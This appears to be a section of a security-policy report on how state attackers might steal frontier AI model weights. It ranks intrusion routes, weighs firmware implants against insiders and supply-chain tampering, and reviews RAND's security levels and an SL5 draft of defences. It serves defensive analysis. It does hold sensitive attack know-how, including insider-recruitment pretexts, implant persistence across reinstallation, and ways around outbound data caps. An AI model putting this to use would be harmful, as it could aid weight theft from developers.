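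| Route | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting existing flaws in AI software | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Tampering with services and equipment | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Entering the building and reaching the machines | 3 | 3 | 4 |
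| Breaking into physically protected hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These scores are expert judgements from 2024, not measured success rates. Some experts gave only ranges or comments, so each score is a rough central estimate. Their answers varied widely on recruiting insiders, tampering with suppliers and physical entry, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. They assumed the target was an average technology company with common protections, unless a route was aimed at a particular defence. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained.

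RAND gives the top score to nine of the 38 routes for OC4 attackers and to 20 for OC5, the top tier. Because those 20 scores are equal, they can't show which route an OC5 attacker would pick, but they suggest that it would rarely lack an alternative to firmware. RAND doesn't score firmware separately. The nearest entry is tampering with services and equipment, where RAND mentions firmware flaws in Gigabyte's servers. That entry also covers printers, chat software and the wiring in the walls, so its high score is weak evidence about firmware.

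### What each route demands

Besides the chance of success, a state has to consider how long a route takes to prepare, who might notice, how many servers it opens and how long the access lasts. The entries below are rough judgements, and a particular operation could differ from them.

| Route | First access | Preparation | Risk of discovery | Reach across a cluster | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
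| Stolen credentials | A deceived or careless employee | Days to months | High where staff monitor logins | Whatever the account can open | Until the credential changes |
| Insider | Someone with legitimate access | Months to years | A recruit may report the approach | Whatever that person may use | While the person keeps the job |
| Ordinary software flaw | A service the attacker can reach | Short if the exploit already exists | Moderate | Every server running the software | Until an update or reinstallation |
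| Supply-chain tampering | A supplier | Often years | Low at the victim, higher if many customers receive the change | Potentially every machine supplied | Until somebody finds it |
| Physical entry | A person in the building | Months | High | A few machines | Depends on what the intruder leaves behind |
| Firmware implant | Usually one of the routes above | Months for each server model | Higher during installation, low afterwards | Every identical server, but each needs an installation | Through reinstallation, perhaps until a firmware update |

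A state can reduce the risk of recruiting an insider. RAND points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for and invent a cause that suits the employee. For example, they might tell somebody who thinks AI progress is too fast that copying a file will help slow it down. If the employee reports the approach, investigators may not be able to trace it to the state.

Supply-chain attacks can last a long time without firmware implants. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 report, discusses the SolarWinds operation in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). The attackers chose more than 200 of the 18,000 organisations that received the malicious update for further malware, and were not caught for about 14 months. A human operator controlled each of those intrusions.

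To install a firmware implant, a state usually first needs access through one of the other routes, so its choice is whether to add an implant once it has that access.

### Why an intruder might leave the firmware alone

Most implants need administrator rights first, and on a GPU server those rights usually already give access to the weights, unless confidential computing protects them. Writing to the flash chip at that point adds work and a risk of discovery.

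Malware in the operating system also takes much less work to make than a firmware implant. VoidLink is a set of malware for Linux cloud servers that the security company Check Point first described in January 2026. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*, Check Point later presented evidence that a single developer had built it almost entirely with AI tools, going from concept to working malware in under a week. VoidLink detects which cloud it is running in and has more than 30 add-on modules. One part runs inside the Linux kernel, where it hides files, processes and network connections, and receives commands through ICMP messages.

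Elastic obtained source code for the kernel part and attributes it to the same Chinese-speaking developer, which is not evidence that a government was involved. The code had gone through at least four generations, for systems from CentOS 7 to Ubuntu 22.04, and the developer had abandoned one way of hiding connections because it made the kernel unstable. A week is therefore too low an estimate for the whole effort, but it was still probably much less work than a new firmware implant, which needs test hardware and a version for each server model.

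Like most such malware, VoidLink would not survive reinstalling Linux from a clean image, because it relies on a script on the disk to reload its kernel part at every start. A kernel that accepts only signed modules should block that part from loading.

But an attacker who loses access can break in again. In 2017, RAND studied about 200 exploits for undisclosed software flaws, supplied by a company that sells them to governments and other customers. The Intercept (2017) reported that the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody disclosed the flaw to the software's maker or an upgrade happened to remove it. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted at least ten years.

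If such exploits expire at a constant rate, the chance that one still works after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/6.9),

or about 65% after three years. A state with three independent exploits for software on the target would have a 96% chance that at least one of them still worked. Exploits may expire faster now that defenders use AI to look for flaws. But leading states also have unusual ways to replace them. Nevo says that China requires researchers and companies with a presence there to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A capable attacker could also break into the channels through which researchers report flaws to software makers.

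### What an implant adds

An attacker can re-enter only if a route to the target is still open, and an operator that discovers an intrusion will probably close as many routes as it can. NEAR AI, which runs AI models for customers, found an intruder in November 2026. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, ended active sessions and patched the faulty program on all the servers that run its models. None of those steps rewrites a flash chip, so if the intruder had installed a firmware implant, it would have survived, and only a forensic review that included firmware could have revealed it.

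An implant also lets a state wait for each new model to arrive on the same servers, which is worth more than a single theft. Stolen credentials could serve the same purpose, but a developer that changes credentials on a schedule can cut off that access without suspecting a theft.

Servers sometimes move between clusters. A server might spend months in a test cluster where many engineers have root, then join the cluster that holds frontier weights. The operator would normally reinstall Linux before the move, which removes VoidLink but not an implant in the flash chip. An attacker who had planted such an implant would then be inside the protected cluster without having broken through its defences. The operator could still catch the implant by using attestation to check the server's firmware before admitting it.

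An attacker who tampers with hardware before delivery can install the implant without breaking into the developer's network. Nevo said in 2024 that GPU firmware usually goes unaudited, unlike much other firmware. NVIDIA's signatures show that it approved the firmware and make it hard for an outsider to replace, but they don't show that anyone has checked the code for flaws.

### The public record of weight theft

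Nobody has publicly documented a state stealing the weights of a frontier model, through firmware or by any other route. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models by 2024, citing news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. In both cases the weights appeared on the public internet, and a state that had stolen weights secretly would not want them published.

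Criminals have since reached weights at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators attributed a breach discovered on 6 October to a well-known, financially motivated group. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the intruders used internal company credentials and in some cases reached partly built AI models.

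In a second breach on 24 October, intruders got into Fireworks' development machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them. The business magazine Inc. Russia lists model weights among the compromised data. Fireworks mainly gives developers access to open models, so these were probably customers' versions of such models rather than frontier weights. Access through credentials and a supplier's systems is enough to explain both breaches.

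States may also get much of what they want without any weights. In September 2026, three American agencies warned that six Chinese companies had been copying the abilities of American models by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the companies collected billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, through millions of requests. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. RAND's experts had given distillation only a 2 for OC4 and a 3 for OC5, but warned that the estimate could change quickly.

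Distillation produces an imitation that may be worse than the original, and it works only on models that outsiders can query. If a developer kept its best model for internal research, a rival state would have to steal the weights or build its own model. Withholding a model therefore blocks the cheapest way to copy it but makes theft more attractive.

American politicians expect attempts at theft. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) published a letter to AI companies that compares stolen weights to a finished product rather than a blueprint. Its first question is about vetting and monitoring staff with privileged access. The letter is evidence of concern but doesn't show that a theft has happened. The lack of a documented theft is not very reassuring, because copying leaves the original weights in place and the victim may never notice.

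### Two targets

How much an implant helps depends on the chance, *p*, that the operator removes the attacker before the copy is complete. Let *s* be the chance that an implant lets the attacker resume, and *q* the chance that installing it exposes the whole operation. Then

success without an implant = 1 − *p*

success with an implant = (1 − *q*)(1 − *p* + *ps*).

Suppose *q* is 5% and *s* is 80%. If the copy takes a few hours and *p* is only 1%, the implant lowers the chance of success from 99% to 95%. If the copy takes months and *p* is 60%, the implant raises it from 40% to 84%. With these invented figures, an implant becomes worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 6%.

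The first kind of target, a lightly defended GPU cloud, has services on the internet, credentials that open many systems, and a fast connection with no strict cap on outgoing data. Fireworks shows how far an intruder can get in such a company with credentials or a supplier's access. A state could copy a model and leave before anyone responded, so it would have little reason to tamper with the firmware. The main exception is a provider that rents out whole physical servers, where a state might put an implant in one machine and wait for a more interesting customer to rent it.

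A stolen password achieves little in an isolated weight enclave if the servers have no direct internet connection, two administrators must approve every sensitive action, each server must pass attestation before receiving weights, and a separate device limits outgoing data. RAND gives digital access to an isolated network a 2 for OC4 and a 4 for OC5, and those scores already assume that the isolation exists.

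Attackers can exploit ordinary software flaws even inside an enclave. The intruder at NEAR AI exploited SGLang, an open-source program that runs AI models, and could have observed customers' requests inside the company's confidential-computing environment. The flaw was in trusted software within that environment, and the hardware protection itself had not failed. The same program has to load the weights, so the attacker could probably read them too. But malware in memory disappears when the server restarts, and copying the weights slowly might need to continue through many restarts.

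| Route | Rank for a lightly defended cloud | Rank for an isolated enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 1 | 6 |
| Ordinary software flaw | 2 | 4 |
| Insider | 3 | 1 |
| Supply-chain tampering | 4 | 2 |
| Firmware implant | 5 | 3, probably with help from an insider or supplier |
| Physical entry | 6 | 5 |

The ranks are judgements about what would attract a leading state, and third and fourth place in the enclave could easily swap. Firmware ranks higher in the enclave mainly because the other routes get worse for the attacker. Attacking firmware also gets harder there, since a developer that builds such an enclave would presumably check firmware at every start. An OC4 operation might find it far easier to bribe an administrator than to defeat a root of trust. A top-tier attacker could do both, and could use the administrator to install the implant.

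The fifth premise is therefore false for most GPU clouds today. A narrower version is plausible for a well-isolated enclave, where a top-tier attacker uses firmware to extend access it gained through a person or a supplier. Better ordinary security makes successful theft less likely overall, but it makes firmware attacks more likely relative to other attacks.

### Whether AI makes firmware attacks cheaper

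This ranking could change if AI greatly reduced the work of attacking firmware. HD Moore's study of BMCs is the best public account of such work. Between 1 July and 2 August 2026, Moore ran 206 sessions with AI models, which used 38 billion tokens and led to 123 confirmed findings. The models generated only 161 million of those tokens, and most of the rest were input they processed repeatedly. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the sessions would have cost $38,000, well within the budget of a criminal group.

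Half of the tokens went on measuring how common the problems were on real networks, 6% on developing exploits, and 5% on unpacking and analysing firmware. These shares don't measure difficulty, because a step that uses few tokens can still take up most of an expert's time, particularly if it involves a physical server that no longer boots.

The work still required a lot of human effort. Moore rated the severity of findings by hand, corrected the rules the models worked under, and confirmed important results on real hardware. Most leads were wrong, and he recorded 396 failed experiments. The tools' output could also be misleading. In one set of 24 analysis runs, 14 ran out of memory but still reported success.

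Moore gave eight models one module of HPE's BMC firmware and tracked twelve issues. All eight found six of the issues, but two others were each found by only one model. Some models described a security check that did not exist in the code. An attacker who used a single model could therefore miss a useful flaw or waste time on a false one, though running several models is cheap.

Moore's results also don't carry over directly to GPU implants. He could download most of the firmware he studied, but he still couldn't analyze some of it. For example, the key to Huawei's older BMC firmware is in a protected chip on the device, so he couldn't decrypt the files without the hardware. After finding a flaw, an attacker would also need several more steps to build a reliable implant that passes attestation on a particular GPU server.

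AI lowers the cost of the competing routes as well. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which an AI agent solved each of a set of hacking challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. VoidLink suggests that AI also lowers the cost of building malware. Unless AI helps with firmware much more than with ordinary intrusion, firmware will remain the more expensive choice. AI may matter most for OC4 operations, which might have lacked the specialists to adapt an implant to a new server, whereas top-tier attackers already have them.

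Defenders can use the same methods. Moore released OOBscan, a free program with 116 checks for management devices from 61 manufacturers. It can test leaked password hashes on the operator's own computer without locking any accounts. It can also exploit some of the flaws it finds, which makes it useful to attackers too.

An AI developer has some advantages over an attacker. It knows exactly which firmware its servers run, information an attacker may first have to steal. It also has the hardware to test that firmware on and can have several models examine each update before installing it. But when the developer finds a flaw, it usually has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it immediately.

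## What protection against a top-tier attacker requires

A developer cannot fix most firmware flaws itself, so it cannot count on keeping every implant out. It also needs ways to detect implants that get in and to prevent those it misses from stealing anything valuable.

| Aim | Main controls | Premise it weakens | What a top-tier attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep implants out | Vetting suppliers, inspecting and testing hardware, closing host-to-BMC channels, isolating management networks | States can place implants on servers of their choice | Alter a chip at the factory, use an unpublished flaw, recruit a technician |
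| Reveal implants | Firmware inventories, attestation, reading chips with separate equipment | Roots of trust and attestation do not reliably stop or reveal implants | Run code in memory after the check, corrupt an official release |
| Make implants useless | Accelerators that deny the host access, signed code only, isolated enclaves, outbound limits | A foothold yields usable weights and a way to get them out | Attack the accelerator itself, sabotage the servers |

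Because any of these controls may fail, RAND asks for several independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if it should hold even after all the others have failed. If a top-tier attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer, the chance of defeating two is 25%, and the chance of defeating eight is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. But if the attacker also has a 5% chance of stealing a single key that opens all eight, the chance of defeating them all rises to about 5.4%. A GPU's signature check, attestation and reference values all depend on NVIDIA, so they are closer to one layer than to three.

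### Keeping implants out

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It requires developers to keep a list of their suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, and to assess them continuously. Developers' contracts must hold subcontractors to the same security duties. Developers must also screen the outside engineers who work on critical hardware, and inspect critical components with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards.

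The draft also requires developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid reports, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling works well for finding design faults, which every unit shares, but poorly for finding tampering with a few units. If an attacker had altered eight accelerators in a delivery of 5,000, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 15% chance of including at least one, and the tests might not detect the tampering even then.

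The draft covers the rest of the server in much less detail and never mentions BMCs. For boot checks on anything other than an accelerator, it relies on the US government's rules for national security systems, which require such checks on "all components that support it". A component that doesn't support boot checks could therefore comply without one. A developer would have to add Moore's BMC measures, such as turning off IPMI and KCS, on its own.

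Updates fix known flaws, but slowly. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for developers to install critical security updates, including firmware and microcode, on production systems within seven days of the manufacturer releasing a fix. Binarly estimates that manufacturers usually take six to eight months to release one, so a developer could meet RAND's deadline every time and still run flawed firmware for half a year.

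### Revealing the ones that get in

The developer first has to inventory the firmware in its servers. A DGX B300 contains 21 kinds, and each requires a known-good value and a reading that does not depend on the firmware being checked. GPUs, network cards and newer drives can supply such a reading through attestation. The switch chips and the GPU tray's management controller mainly report a version number, so a technician would have to use separate equipment to read the chips for those parts on some servers, choosing different servers each time so that an attacker could not predict which.

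The timing of firmware checks matters as much as their coverage. An attacker with a fast connection could copy a terabyte of weights in a few hours, so a weekly check might reveal the theft only after it had happened. The SL5 draft requires attestation before an accelerator receives data. The accelerator must prove its identity and which firmware it is running to the sender, without relying on the host. Accelerators must also authenticate one another before they exchange anything. After that, the developer must keep verifying their attestation reports and store the results in a log that shows any tampering.

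RAND's SL5 benchmark adds frequent (for example, weekly) physical inspections for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. A careful inspector might find an interposer on a memory module, but would not find a changed circuit inside a chip or malicious code that exists only in memory.

### Making an implant useless

The strictest requirements in the SL5 draft concern the accelerator, which has to protect the weights even if everything else in the server is compromised. The weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from part of its memory, decrypts the weights there and runs the model. Before it restores the host's access, it encrypts everything the host will be able to read. Root access on the host is not enough to change these settings. An implant in the UEFI firmware, the BMC or a network card could read only encrypted data.

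For this to work, the accelerator needs several features in hardware:

- an identity that the manufacturer builds in, and a store for keys that the host cannot reach
- encryption on the links between accelerators
- protection against physical tampering around the processor cores and memory, where the weights are readable
- a check that rejects any firmware the manufacturer has not signed, even if the attacker controls the host
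- a check that every other program has a signature before it runs, including the small programs that do the model's arithmetic.

Signatures do not stop a hostile host from combining approved operations to leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences of operations, or the developer could merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them leaks anything, alone or in combination. The developer can merge operations without the chip maker's help, but doing so may make its own software more complicated.

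The draft places the accelerators in a Weight Enclave, inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single site. Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody may write or try out code interactively. Sensitive operations on weights require two people. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media. No network may connect two enclaves.

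An implant might try to get around the cap by radio. RAND cites research showing that a computer's memory modules can act as a radio transmitter. The draft therefore requires shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. At SL4, RAND also proposes that developers look for routes the designers missed by running harmless software that constantly tries to contact the internet from inside the protected area.

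If all of this worked, an implant in the host could not read the weights, and one that obtained them anyway could not send them out fast enough to be useful. It could still stop the servers or corrupt a training run. Lisa Thiergart, the task force's co-lead, argues in her 2025 talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* that states will have more reason to sabotage one another as AI begins to automate AI research, even if they no longer need to steal. Enclaves and outbound limits do little against sabotage, so a developer that fears it still has to keep implants out or find them.

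### Firmware in RAND's benchmarks

RAND's benchmarks came out almost two years before the SL5 draft and cover all of a developer's security. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing hardware | Reputable suppliers that the developer has reviewed | An audit of the source code behind all hardware | Built in-house, or recommended by an extremely reliable source such as the national security community |
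| Checking hardware and firmware | Critical updates within seven days; frequent comparison of security software with a protected clean copy | Automatic verification before a device joins the network; a continuing search for intruders | Frequent physical inspection; mathematical proof that key hardware components are correct |
| Weights in use | Restricted software interfaces | Confidential computing that also resists physical attack, when available | An isolated network, or a sealed hardware module that cannot output the weights |
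| Data leaving | A cap on some interfaces, for example 1% of the weights' size a year | A hardware cap on all connections, for example 5% a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network, with several people approving each transfer |

Firmware requirements increase most between SL3 and SL4. At SL3, a developer can choose a reputable supplier and install its updates promptly. At SL4, someone must examine the source code, and RAND identifies network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap. A developer cannot arrange that review alone, because the manufacturer decides who sees the code. SL4 is meant to protect against ordinary state operations, so a developer would need the manufacturer's help well before it faced a top-tier attacker.

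RAND and the task force differ on suppliers at SL5. RAND would restrict the developer to hardware it built itself or that a highly trusted source recommended. The task force's draft calls for several suppliers where that is feasible and other safeguards where it is not. Thiergart justifies this by saying there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States. The draft is more practical for a developer buying thousands of GPUs, but it requires more trust in their manufacturer.

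RAND's allowance of 50 gigabytes a month could let a half-terabyte copy leave in ten months, so protecting a model of that size depends more on the people who approve transfers than on the cap. RAND warns against setting limits by a model's full size, because a thief might shrink the copy by rounding the weights, or take only part of a model that consists of many specialised sections. It recommends assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the whole.

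### What the SL5 draft leaves open

The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft links this schedule to when AI could do most AI research, and cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare. Later versions will have to map the rest onto existing government standards.

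The accelerator is the greatest risk to the schedule. Security features take years to develop and have to be in a chip's design before it goes to the factory. A chip that developers can buy in 2028 is probably in design already. The draft's open questions include whether suitable accelerators will exist in time and whether the controls on sequences of operations can work for real training and research.

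It also gives no figure for the outbound limit, because that depends on the model's size and the attacker the developer is defending against. It leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, whether a company can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether a company's certification of its own building would mean much. Any of these could determine whether an attacker gets an implant in through a person rather than a technical flaw.

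The six-month switch is harder if a state has already compromised the servers, because isolating a cluster does not remove implants from its flash chips. The developer would have to check every component from outside or start with new hardware, and six months is a short time to replace a large cluster.

### What developers claim

Public commitments have fallen far short of SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo compared the policies that two companies had published by 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professional hackers, but not criminal syndicates or insiders. According to Nevo, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was arguing for government action, and the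 comparison shows only where the companies stood in 2025, since they revise these policies.

Anthropic has said that its outbound limits and related measures protect the weights against non-state attackers. This claim is stronger than DeepMind's commitment, but it still doesn't cover the state attackers who would build firmware implants.

A policy does not show what a company does. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that some of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that a few were much further behind. She called this her own estimate and gave no evidence for individual companies.

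The SL5 draft thanks senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, among its contributors, but says this does not mean they endorse it. Their involvement suggests that the companies take the preparation seriously, but does not show that any of them has met any of its requirements. An independent audit would be much better evidence. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing methods for such audits seventh in importance, which suggests that the field has not settled how to do one.

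### The dispute over feasibility

In 2024, RAND stated that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo still argues for preparing now. If a model became vital to national security tomorrow, he writes, the United States would be years away from being able to protect it. Companies will not close this gap by themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind its rivals. He proposes that the government pay for research on secure hardware and eventually for protected data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

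Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-tier attacker, while others thought that the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker. RAND doesn't say how many experts held each view, but it found much more agreement about SL1 and SL2. Few outsiders have seen a top-tier operation, so there is little shared evidence that could settle the disagreement.

The strongest reason for doubt is that people constantly query a useful model, engineers modify it, and its outputs have to leave the building. RAND gives the example of capping outgoing data at 5% of the model's size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, that allows 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second, which is enough text for about eight simultaneous users at 200 bytes per second each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible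 with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

The supporters have two answers. RAND suggests a sealed module that can run or fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. This would allow public service without relying on a tight cap. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and in 2026 Gekker and colleagues' experts still listed it as something to develop. The SL5 draft instead assumes that a developer will use its best models mainly for internal research, where most of the data can stay inside. Thiergart concedes that nobody yet knows whether a developer can keep running models for others at SL5, so the two sides are closer on public services than they first appear.

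The other main objection is that such protection would slow research. Under the draft, a researcher who wants to examine the weights directly has to get code tested and signed first. Training one model across several sites may become impossible, or depend on couriers carrying drives between them. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting it to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart agrees with the critics that dividing information as strictly as the US government does would reduce productivity too much, that official clearances take too long, and that most engineers would refuse to move to a remote site.

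Supporters reply that most research does not need direct access. The draft allows quick experiments on the wider isolated network, outside the enclave. RAND describes an interface through which researchers could run any code on the weights, as long as each researcher took out no more than about a gigabyte a month. Nevo adds that preparing for SL5 does not slow anyone down, because developers would accept the restrictions only if a model became important enough. This answers the objection only until developers adopt the restrictions, which would probably happen when competition was fiercest and delay would hurt them most.

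Technical controls also don't stop a state from trying again. Gekker and colleagues' experts gave their top ranking to a government strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Such a strategy aims to influence whether a state attacks at all, which no server setting can change. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that several of the recommendations could benefit it. They don't list the deterrence strategy among those recommendations.

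Thiergart thinks the SL5 effort started about three years late but can at least make attacks much more expensive. That is a reasonable aim even if the most pessimistic experts are right, because a state can mount only a handful of top-tier operations at a time. Nevo proposes small pilot data centres that would run models but not train them. These could provide some of the missing evidence. He also wants American intelligence agencies to attack important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished flaws, insiders' passwords and physical intrusion. If they attacked such a pilot and repeatedly got the weights out, the doubters would have a strong case, but if they failed, it would be the first good evidence that a model in use can be protected from a determined state.
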